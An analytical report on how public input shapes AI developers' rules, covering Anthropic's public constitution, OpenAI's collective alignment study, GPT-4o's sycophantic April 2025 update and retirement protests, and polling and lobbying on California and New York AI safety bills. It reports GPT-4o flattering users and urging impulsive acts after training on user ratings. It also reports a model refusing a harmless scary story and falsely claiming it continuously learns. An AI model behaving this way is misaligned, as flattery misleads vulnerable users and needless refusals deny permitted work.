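To see what difference the list made, Anthropic trained two small models in the same way except for the constitution, using the public's list for one and its own for the other. The public's model and Anthropic's scored almost the same on a broad test of knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%, respectively) and on school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). On a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question leaves out the relevant facts, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, which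 included disability and physical appearance.

Human raters also chatted with pairs of models and picked the more helpful or more harmless reply. Their choices showed no significant difference in helpfulness. On harmlessness, Huang and colleagues report that the model trained on Anthropic's list scored 22 points higher on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess. That lead was barely statistically significant, and by the usual Elo formula it means winning about 53% of comparisons. Anthropic's earlier account had reported no significant difference. The paper's table of scores also labels the measure "harmfulness", while its text calls it "harmlessness". If the text is right, public input made this model very slightly less safe in the raters' eyes.

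Some replies from the public's model were more cautious without protecting anyone. It declined to write a very scary story about death, apparently because one of its principles favoured the "least scary" response. Another principle, about learning from mistakes, seems to have made the model less accurate. When asked whether it could learn new things, it said that it was designed to continuously learn and improve, while the model trained on Anthropic's list correctly said that its knowledge came from its initial training. The people who wrote the principle probably meant it as advice on good conduct, not as a description of the software.

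The experiment is a weak test of how far public rules can change a model. Anthropic used the same training prompts for both constitutions, although some of the public's principles had little to do with those prompts. It later said this was probably a mistake. The team also had no direct way to measure whether either model followed its constitution.

### How OpenAI compared people's judgements with its own rules

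OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour in a document called the Model Spec. In February 2025, the company announced changes to it in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). Pilot studies with about 1,000 people had informed some of those changes. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published in August, describes a fuller exercise. The company recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their views in their own language.

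Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best reply. Without reading the Model Spec, they ranked four replies to each prompt and explained their ranking. OpenAI generated three of the replies to represent different opinions on how to answer, and the fourth came from GPT-4o, then a widely used model.

OpenAI then told a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, to rank the same replies using only OpenAI's own rules, the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement over pairs of replies, random guessing would have scored 50%.

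The 80% may overstate how well the written rules match people's views. Many rules in the Spec are open to interpretation, and OpenAI had previously trained the ranker on human preference data. Where a rule was vague, the rankings may have reflected what people tend to like rather than the rule itself. OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably influenced the rankings.

OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted new wording and tested whether it brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It did not take the final wording back to participants, so it can't be sure that it understood them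 correctly.

### What OpenAI adopted and what it held back

Most disagreements were about the limits of acceptable speech, including political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI changed its guidelines on generating political content in response. This change is hard to classify as more or less cautious, because such guidelines deal with fairness between viewpoints as well as the danger of manipulation.

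The two requests that OpenAI did not adopt both clearly asked for less caution. Participants were more willing than the company to let a model write political content tailored to particular people. OpenAI declined, citing the risk of large-scale individual targeting. Participants also favoured allowing erotica for consenting adults, and OpenAI deferred that change. The February 2025 Spec already allowed erotica in some contexts, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Its ban on the targeted manipulation of political views, however, belonged to the highest level of rules, which neither users nor app developers can override.

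Across the two exercises, the request that most clearly could have weakened protection against serious harm was to allow tailored political content. This would let a campaign send a different letter to each of a million voters, based on what it knew about them, though a participant who read one letter to one undecided voter might reasonably find it harmless. OpenAI says participants judged individual prompts without necessarily considering such effects, and did not weigh one principle against another. For example, it says people could approve of erotica without thinking about children's safety or users' emotional reliance on a chatbot.

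At least one of the participants' wishes leaned towards caution. OpenAI's researchers inferred from one conversation that people would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed. Many other views were no more or less cautious than the company's. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness, objectivity and admitting uncertainty.

OpenAI also says that rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy are less likely to change. This protects the most important rules from public requests to loosen them but, taken at face value, would also make them harder to tighten. A safety floor would instead set a minimum standard that public input may raise but not lower.

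### Questions the companies did not ask

A participant in the 2023 experiment could have proposed that Anthropic not build a stronger model until it had shown that the current one was safe, but the statement would have had almost no chance of reaching the final list. Every principle had to begin with something like "Choose the response that", and a rule about what a company may build can't be put that way. Moderators also removed statements that did not concern the chatbot's values. One said that "AI should be restricted from those with a criminal record" and that developers should set up the product to limit illegal activities. This was a request for caution about who should have access, rather than about how the model should reply.

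Even without this problem, the scoring rule would probably have kept out a statement about pace. In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. If Polis had found two groups with those opinions, the statement would have scored 0.76 × 0.54 = 0.41, far below the cut-off of 0.723. Polis does not group people by party, and opinion in 2023 may have been different, but the example shows that a statement can fail despite clear majority support.

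OpenAI's participants had even less opportunity to raise the subject. Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment* records one of the prompts, which asked for a steamy novella about honeymooners in Santorini. A participant who thought OpenAI was developing AI recklessly could only rank four replies to that prompt.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover public input into organisational or governance decisions. They warn that it could do harm by distracting from work on that kind of input or by seeming suitable for it. Both exercises fit the preference of the AI researchers in the UCL survey, who wanted to involve the public only once the work existed.

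An earlier project was more closely tied to decisions about when to release a model. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project and OpenAI ran a pilot that asked the US public to rank the risks of AI. According to OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, the ranking was meant to inform how developers evaluate models and what criteria they set for release. If a company requires a model to pass tests for the risks people fear most before releasing it, public input can delay the release even though nobody asked the public about speed.

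### Later surveys that touched on pace

Anthropic's first large survey of the general public did offer slower development as an answer. Between 1 November and 11 December 2025, YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over from its online panel. Anthropic (2026) published the results in June as the first Anthropic Public Record. YouGov asked people what should happen to ensure that AI is developed in humanity's interest, and let them choose up to three answers.

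| Answer | Share who put it in their top three |
|---|---|
| Hold AI companies legally liable for harm | 47% |
| Prioritise safety over growth | 44% |
| Create independent watchdogs with real power | 29% |
| Slow AI development for safety | 27% |

The 27% is not comparable with the 64% who told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, because someone who agrees with that majority might still use their three choices on liability, safety before growth and a watchdog. Some of the other answers could also slow AI as a side effect, since a company that puts safety before growth will sometimes have to wait. Between 44% and 71% of people chose slowing down, safety before growth or both, depending on how many chose both. The survey shows that slowing AI is a top priority for about a quarter of Americans, but not how many others would welcome it.

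People who used AI every day both at work and at home, about 6% of Americans, were much less likely to say that AI development should be slowed or stopped. But 74% of them wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, compared with 71% of all respondents.

Anthropic responded to the results by pointing to policies it had recently proposed, including mandatory independent safety tests and government power to block or recall dangerous AI systems. These policies fit the public's wish for regulation and, to some extent, for precaution. Anthropic does not claim that the survey prompted the proposals, and it makes no commitment about the pace of its own work in its account of the results.

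In December 2025 Anthropic also used a version of Claude to interview 80,508 Claude account holders in 159 countries about their hopes and concerns. Anthropic said it wanted to learn what "AI going well" would mean to people who already used the technology. The participants were users who chose to take part, not a sample of the public.

In July 2026 Anthropic tried a more open format. In *Inviting hard questions* (2026), it asked people to send in any question about AI, gave "Who decides the rules for AI?" as an example, and promised to report publicly what it did in response. People can use this to ask about the pace of AI development, but those who write in are volunteers, and Anthropic still decides which questions lead to action.

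### Why the companies keep the final say

OpenAI mainly argues that a company can see things participants can't. Its reviewers weighed people's preferences against its safety policy, changes it was already planning, the risk of mass manipulation and practical limits, such as whether a model can reliably detect a user's intent. The case of tailored political messages supports this argument, because the danger came from repeating a reply on a vast scale, and nobody could see that danger by ranking replies to a single prompt.

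Anthropic's 2023 account gives a more technical reason. Its researchers doubted that they could have trained their models without close help from the method's inventors. Their first models answered "hey" by apologising for inappropriate and harmful replies that they had never given. The team fixed this by giving less weight to the training data on harmlessness. Even if citizens had written every principle, engineers would still have had to make such choices, which affect a model's behaviour as much as the principles do.

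Both companies have kept control of their rules since then. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic calls the document that now guides Claude its own vision for the model's values and behaviour. OpenAI reorganised its rules around five values in October 2026, as it explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It also says it is investing in methods such as collective alignment to help "keep humanity in control" of how people use AI and how AI behaves.

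The objection to this arrangement is that a company determines much of the answer by choosing the question, which political scientists call agenda control. A company that asks only how its chatbot should behave will learn that people broadly agree with it, and can then describe its product as shaped by the public, even if most of those people would have preferred it to wait. Both companies partly acknowledge this. OpenAI lists among its study's limits that its choice of prompts shaped the feedback. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), which concerns usage data and not public consultation, says that the analyses AI labs publish "often answer the lab's questions" and not those of outside researchers.

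The companies may have had reasons for keeping the agenda narrow other than avoiding an awkward answer. The teams that ran these exercises worked on model behaviour and asked about something they could change. Asking 1,000 people how fast to build AI would also have misled them if nobody intended to act on their answers. Independent pollsters had already reported that many people think AI is moving too fast, so the companies did not need their own surveys to learn this.

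That defence explains why a team working on chatbot behaviour left pace out, but not why the whole company should. Companies that want to keep the final say also have a problem with public trust. In Anthropic's own survey, only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, compared with 43% who trusted independent experts. A company could keep control of technical details and still ask the public what evidence it should have to produce before releasing a stronger model.

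## GPT-4o: when users wanted the less cautious product

The best evidence that public input can make an AI system less safe comes from GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025. In April 2025 OpenAI trained an update partly on users' ratings, and the resulting model flattered people to a harmful degree. In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o. After users protested, the company restored it within a week, although OpenAI's own tests found that the replacement handled people in distress better.

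### How ratings made the model flatter people

OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, behaviour that AI researchers call sycophancy.

The problem came from the last stage of training. OpenAI has a model write replies to prompts, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover things like whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

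Adding a new signal can make training favour flattery even if nobody alters the old one. Suppose, as an invented example, that an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up a share *w* of the total score, the honest reply gets 0.8 − 0.3*w* and the flattering one gets 0.6 + 0.3*w*. Once *w* exceeds one-third, the flattering reply scores higher and training favours it.

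Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky because he doubted anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong.

Users' approval also helped the update get released. OpenAI had tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and its automated tests looked good, though none measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

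OpenAI had a commercial reason to listen to them. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, describes how the company dealt with its chatbot's effects on vulnerable people. By April 2025, according to a reprint in the Khaleej Times, the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the spring model, but others overruled them, according to an extract on Slashdot.

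OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a few days was enough to reach many people.

Users helped cause the problem and also helped expose it. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI thanks the people who spoke up and says it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how someone felt about one reply at the time. A man who clicks it when ChatGPT calls his business plan brilliant has not asked for a chatbot that praises every plan, and he may be furious to find out that it does. Economists would call the click a revealed preference, inferred from behaviour, and the later complaint a stated preference. In April, OpenAI trained on revealed preferences and then had to correct course, partly because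 of stated ones.

Ratings also give heavy users far more influence, because every message is another chance to rate a response. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not be the cause, since lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. Either way, a company that learns from clicks and return visits learns most from users who are doing worse on average.

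### The protest that brought GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that subscribers to Plus, a paid version of ChatGPT, would be able to keep using GPT-4o (reproduced in Willison, 2025). On 12 August he announced that the model was back, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025). Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits* reports that free users still got only GPT-5.

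Many of the protesters wrote as if they had lost a friend. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag #keep4o during those days. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Posts complaining about the loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to mention rights (27.7% against 14.9%), so some of the anger was about how OpenAI had made the change.

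The protest was loud, but it is hard to tell how many people shared its aims. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers a much larger set of 61,846 posts, written by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, an average of almost ten posts each. Among posts that made a demand, 42% wanted OpenAI to restore or keep GPT-4o, and 46% wanted the company to explain and answer for its decisions. These shares are rough because Wu had an AI model sort the posts and has not finished checking its accuracy.

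OpenAI had evidence that GPT-4o was the less safe model. Its *Helping people when they need it most* says that GPT-5 was better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance and gave poor answers in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o. In October the company had clinicians compare GPT-4o with an improved GPT-5 on difficult conversations. It published the results in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), with estimates of how many users have such conversations.

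| Type of conversation | Fewer undesired answers from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o | Answers reviewed | Share of weekly users showing possible signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% | 677 | 0.07% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 630 | 0.15% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 42% | 507 | 0.15% |

OpenAI chose the conversations and defined what counted as a good answer, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the MIT lab also found that the newer model did much better in simulated mental health crises, though it still struggled when users said they felt addicted to chatbots. The percentages in the last column are small, but 0.15% of 500 million people is 750,000.

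When OpenAI brought GPT-4o back, it probably gave some vulnerable subscribers a worse model than they would otherwise have used. They had asked for it, and some may have done so because of the quality that made it risky. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If that is right, the strength of a protest is poor evidence that the product is good for the protesters. But a protest doesn't by itself show that the product manipulated them, since people also protest when a library closes.

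GPT-4o lasted another six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and newer models now had more of the warmth people had missed. The 0.1% figure understates the model's appeal if free users could not choose it, as in August. Its supporters weren't satisfied with the replacements. Wu found that posting peaked around the retirement, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported on people trying to recreate the model themselves.

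The protesters lost GPT-4o, but OpenAI says their feedback directly shaped its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds. In the same announcement, OpenAI promised to reduce "overly cautious or preachy responses".

### Where OpenAI overruled its users

OpenAI did not give users everything they wanted. Its *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, announced that ChatGPT would soon pass some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. A person who chose GPT-4o for its warmth and then wrote about acute distress might get the next answer from GPT-5. OpenAI made the change because, it said, reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently.

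Users noticed the switching later that month, and some accused the company of treating adults like children, according to *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*. About 21% of the posts with demands in Wu's collection opposed routing, safety mechanisms or other limits on the model's behaviour. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the switch was temporary and applied message by message, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. OpenAI kept the system, which works much like a safety floor because users can choose a model but can't have it handle the most delicate messages.

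According to the Slashdot extract, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025 and told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

That same month Altman promised to relax many of ChatGPT's restrictions and, from around December, to allow erotica for adults who had verified their age. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) quotes him as saying that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". Altman replied to critics of the plan that OpenAI was not the world's "moral police" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*, 2025). Participants in OpenAI's collective alignment study had also favoured allowing erotica for adults, so the demand did not come only from fans of GPT-4o.

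OpenAI delayed the feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, says that advisers feared unhealthy attachments, staff doubted that the project fitted the company's mission, and investors saw little profit for the risk. Engineers also struggled to filter out illegal scenarios. The age-estimation software was wrong about 10% of the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that it mistook roughly 12% of minors for adults and that ChatGPT had 100 million underage users a week. Those figures imply that about 12 million minors could have passed as adults. In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*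 (2026).

### Users of a product and the public at large

In all these episodes, people were reacting to their own experience of a product. Nobody asked a sample of the public whether companies should release chatbots that some people become attached to, or how much safety testing they should do first. Those questions concern everyone, including people who have never used ChatGPT. If a flattering chatbot encourages a woman to stop taking her medication, she may give it a thumbs-up, but her husband and children, who will live with the consequences, have no way to rate it.

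User ratings and poll answers can therefore conflict even when both accurately reflect what people want. Users who rate a reply know whether it was pleasant but, like the participants in OpenAI's collective alignment study, usually can't judge its effects at scale. Poll respondents are at least invited to think about the country as a whole, but they have less experience with the product.

The wider public may be uneasy about what GPT-4o's admirers valued. Most American adults in Pew's 2024 survey were seriously concerned about AI reducing connection between people, but the question did not mention warm or flirtatious chatbots, so it can't show how many would want OpenAI to make its models less warm.

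Politicians and campaigners have pressed for protections for children, but they are not a sample of the public either. Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley was already circulating a draft bill to ban AI companions for minors when Altman announced the erotica plan. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, Elgan (2026) reports that OpenAI barred the teen version from suggesting that it has personal feelings for the user. Elgan argues that the company could protect adults the same way but prefers not to.

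Separate versions could satisfy both adults who want fewer restrictions and cautious parents, but only if the protections work. The advocacy group Common Sense Media tested the teen version and found that promised safeguards were failing (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). The group called the product an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

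The contrast between users and the public is limited because many people belong to both groups. About half of American adults use chatbots, and most of the frequent AI users in Annenberg's summer survey thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. A nurse could, without contradicting herself, pay for ChatGPT because its warmth helps her unwind, resent being switched to a stiffer model in the middle of a conversation, and want independent experts to test the next generation of models before release.

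Some precautions don't make the product noticeably worse for users. OpenAI tested safety summaries, a later feature meant to help ChatGPT recognise risks that emerge gradually, and found no meaningful preference between replies with and without them in everyday chats.

Other precautions would force the nurse to choose between the precaution and GPT-4o. If the law required every chatbot to pass a test for emotional reliance, GPT-4o might well have failed, and she would have lost it because of a rule she supported. She might think the test was worth losing it, or she might never have connected the rule with the chatbot she talks to at four in the morning. A pollster could find out by asking whether people would still want such a test if it meant losing a model they liked.

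## AI laws with majority support and the companies that opposed them

Lawmakers have tried several times to require the kind of safety test that most Americans say in polls that they want. The best-known attempt was California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which the state legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September. Several leading AI companies fought the bill, and supporters and opponents each published polls that seemed to show voters agreeing with them. California and New York later passed milder laws, and federal politicians tried to stop states from regulating AI. In the 2026 congressional elections, people who had made money from AI spent heavily on both sides of the debate over regulation.

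### What SB 1047 would have done

The bill, by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before releasing a model, a developer would have had to assess whether it could help someone cause mass casualties or similar damage. The developer would also have had to keep the ability to shut the model down and hire outside auditors. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and the state could have sued a company that broke the rules. This precaution was limited because companies would have judged the results of their assessments themselves, without needing a regulator's permission to release a model.

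The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition of business groups against the bill. CalChamber (2024) also cites letters criticizing the bill from academic AI researchers and the senior Democrat on the US House science committee. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* presents the technology industry's argument that the harms were "theoretical" but the compliance costs, and the uncertainty about which models the bill covered, were real. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quotes the AI Alliance, a group of companies and research bodies, which called the requirements technically infeasible.

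Some of the arguments were about things the bill did not contain. Brookings (2024) found that people described the bill as everything from "light-touch" to "authoritarian", and that possible misrepresentations of its text influenced the final amendments.

Some AI company employees disagreed with their employers. At least 113 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter to Newsom supporting the bill, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and so might give the public a false sense of security.

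### How the pollsters got opposite results

In the AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), 59% of voters supported the bill and 20% opposed it. Republicans supported it by 44% to 33%. The institute, which supported the bill, told voters that it would require safety tests and make developers liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they "did not take appropriate precautions". It then described supporters' worries about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and opponents' worry that small and open-source developers would suffer most.

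The California Chamber of Commerce instead asked about a new state agency that would decide how companies could develop AI, and about fines of tens of millions of dollars for small startups. It added that "burdensome regulations" like SB 1047 might drive companies, investment and jobs out of California, and gave no argument in favour of the bill. Given that description, 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it.

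Wiener called this a push poll about "a made-up bill no one is authoring", according to The American Prospect. A Democratic strategist told the magazine it was surprising that such a question had produced only 46% opposition. That is a fair point, since 46% is not a majority. But AIPI's wording also favored its own side. Few people will defend a company that caused a catastrophe after failing to take appropriate precautions, and the dispute was partly about whether the bill defined those precautions sensibly.

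The best check was a new poll that AIPI wrote with Dean Ball, a Mercatus Center researcher who was sceptical of regulating AI. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that more than 6 in 10 voters supported SB1047. Leaving out people with no opinion makes the polls easier to compare.

| Poll, 2024 | What the question told voters | Support | Oppose | Support among those with an opinion |
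|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI | Tests, liability for careless companies, an argument from each side | 59% | 20% | 75% |
| AIPI with Dean Ball | Arguments that a supporter and a sceptic had agreed on | More than 60% | 1 for every 2.5 supporters | About 71% |
| California Chamber of Commerce | A new agency, fines on startups, lost jobs | 28% | 46% | 38% |

Support among people with an opinion was therefore about four points lower when a sceptic helped with the wording, too small a drop to show that the bill's support depended on AIPI's slant. With the Chamber's wording, support was 37 points lower. Most voters probably knew little about SB 1047 and were judging whichever bill the pollster described to them. They supported it when it was described as making large companies test for catastrophes and opposed it when it was described as fining startups. The actual bill, with its $100 million threshold,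 was closer to AIPI's description.

Other polls found even more support, but they also included descriptions of the proposal. *California Likely Voter Survey* put support at 77%. A year after the veto, when no particular bill was at stake, *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025) found that majorities of 1,601 Californians put safety before innovation and wanted the state to require testing of advanced AI. This suggests that support for testing did not depend on the campaign for SB 1047.

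### What survived in SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It does not ban companies from releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, co-written by Assemblymember Alex Bores, in June 2025. That version banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on changes before signing a version much closer to SB 53. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter sympathetic to regulation, reported the changes in December 2025 under the headline that Hochul "guts the RAISE Act".

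So both states moved from precaution towards disclosure. Californians who wanted AI regulated got some of what they asked for. They can read a company's own account of its testing, but a dangerous model can still go on the market before anyone has shown it is safe.

### Attempts to stop states from regulating AI

While these bills were pending, the industry's allies in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI, which lawyers call pre-emption. In May 2025 the House narrowly passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) presents a survey by the group, which campaigns for children's online safety, and the firm Echelon Insights. Nearly three in five likely voters opposed the ban, including half of Republicans, according to Public Citizen.

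The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The ban had more support among senators than that margin suggests. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* describes how Senator Marsha Blackburn announced a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz, the ban's main champion, and abandoned it less than 24 hours later. After the deal collapsed, nobody had anything to gain by defending the ban, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

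Republican leaders considered attaching pre-emption to a defence bill that November. In a YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, 57% opposed the plan and 19% supported it. Trump voters opposed it by 43% to 25%. The question mentioned using military spending legislation, so some respondents may have objected more to the procedure than to pre-emption itself. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

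These polls don't show that people prefer state laws to a federal one. In the Chamber's 2024 poll, 51% of Californian voters said AI policy was best handled federally and 25% said by the states. In the Echelon poll, voters trusted states over the federal government by more than three to one. The samples and questions differed, but the two views are compatible. A voter might think a national law would be best and still not want Congress to cancel California's before passing one.

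Congress had passed no general AI safety law by early December 2026. The most discussed proposal combined federal rules with limits on the states, and came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Transformer covered it under the title *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) surveyed both members' districts and reported widespread opposition. But the group campaigns against the large technology companies and called the bill a "mile-wide legal loophole", so its polling deserves the same caution as the Chamber's. After the November elections, Trahan (2026) argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters had backed guardrails and that her party should not wait until 2028 to deliver them.

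### Where each developer stood

**Anthropic** asked for changes to SB 1047, including having the state penalise companies after a catastrophe instead of enforcing safety rules beforehand. After lawmakers accepted some of its requests, it told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It opposed the ten-year ban on state laws and endorsed SB 53. AIPI's *Poll: Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047* found 65% in favour of the bill as it then stood, and reports that voters preferred this stronger bill and disagreed with Anthropic's proposed changes.

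**OpenAI** opposed SB 1047 and said that rules for the most capable models should come from the federal government. In 2025 it asked the Trump administration to shield developers from state laws, arguing in part that China might otherwise catch up. It asked Newsom to let companies satisfy California's rules by complying with federal or European ones, and it welcomed SB 53 after he signed it.

**Google** also opposed SB 1047 and asked the administration to override state rules for frontier models, but it has been less prominent in campaigns than its rivals.

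**Meta** opposed SB 1047 because it feared liability for what others did with models it had released for anyone to download. It called SB 53 a positive step. It also set up its own super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, to support friendly candidates for state office. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reports that Meta spent $5.8 million on federal lobbying in one quarter of 2025, compared with $1.01 million for Anthropic and $920,000 for OpenAI.

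**xAI's** founder, Elon Musk, supported SB 1047, although he competes with all of the other companies and few people in the industry had expected him to back it.

### Whether they rejected the goal or the method

Companies opposing these laws have mainly argued that fifty states would produce fifty sets of rules, that delay would help China, and that the bills imposed badly drafted duties. A company that objects only to a law's method should accept another method that protects people equally well.

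The complaint about a patchwork of state laws passes this test only if the company supports a national standard at least as strict. The ten-year ban set no standard, and Congress had not passed one, so a developer that backed the ban was asking the public to go without rules until Congress acted. The complaint was also weaker for frontier safety than for AI in general, because New York had largely copied California's law. Still, a company with customers in every state has good reason to want one set of rules, and many voters seem to agree that the federal government should write them.

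The argument about China is an objection to the goal of these laws rather than to their drafting. If a few months' delay would be dangerous, it would be just as dangerous under a federal law as under a Californian one. The companies may be right, but then they disagree with the public about how much delay to accept. Public Citizen cites a 2024 AIPI poll in which 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful approach to being first to build extremely powerful AI. The poll is imperfect evidence, because AIPI described the careful approach as a way of keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries.

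Polls can't settle complaints about drafting, because someone who supports safety tests in principle has no way of knowing whether a particular liability clause would make a university lab liable for a stranger's crime. The companies' responses to the amended bill are better evidence. Anthropic moved towards support, which suggests that it objected mostly to the method, although one of the changes it had wanted would have removed much of the precaution. OpenAI, Google and Meta stayed opposed. OpenAI and Meta later accepted a law based on disclosure, so they were not against all regulation. They resisted the parts that could have stopped or delayed a release, which were closest to what cautious voters wanted.

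The industry also claimed that the harms were theoretical, but voters who want proof of safety first think a possible harm can justify a rule before it happens.

### Money in the 2026 midterms

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025 to elect candidates who favoured light regulation and one national rulebook. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brockman withdrew a further $25 million after a backlash from OpenAI staff, and that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had helped to found the network.

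The largest group on the other side, Public First, also depended on AI money. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts Anthropic's gifts to Public First's non-profit arm at $40 million. Anthropic barred the use of its money for elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the Public First network. Two newer groups attacked candidates they considered too close to the industry. Guardrails Alliance drew on AI workers and teachers' unions, and a former aide to Kamala Harris helped lead Tomorrow Together.

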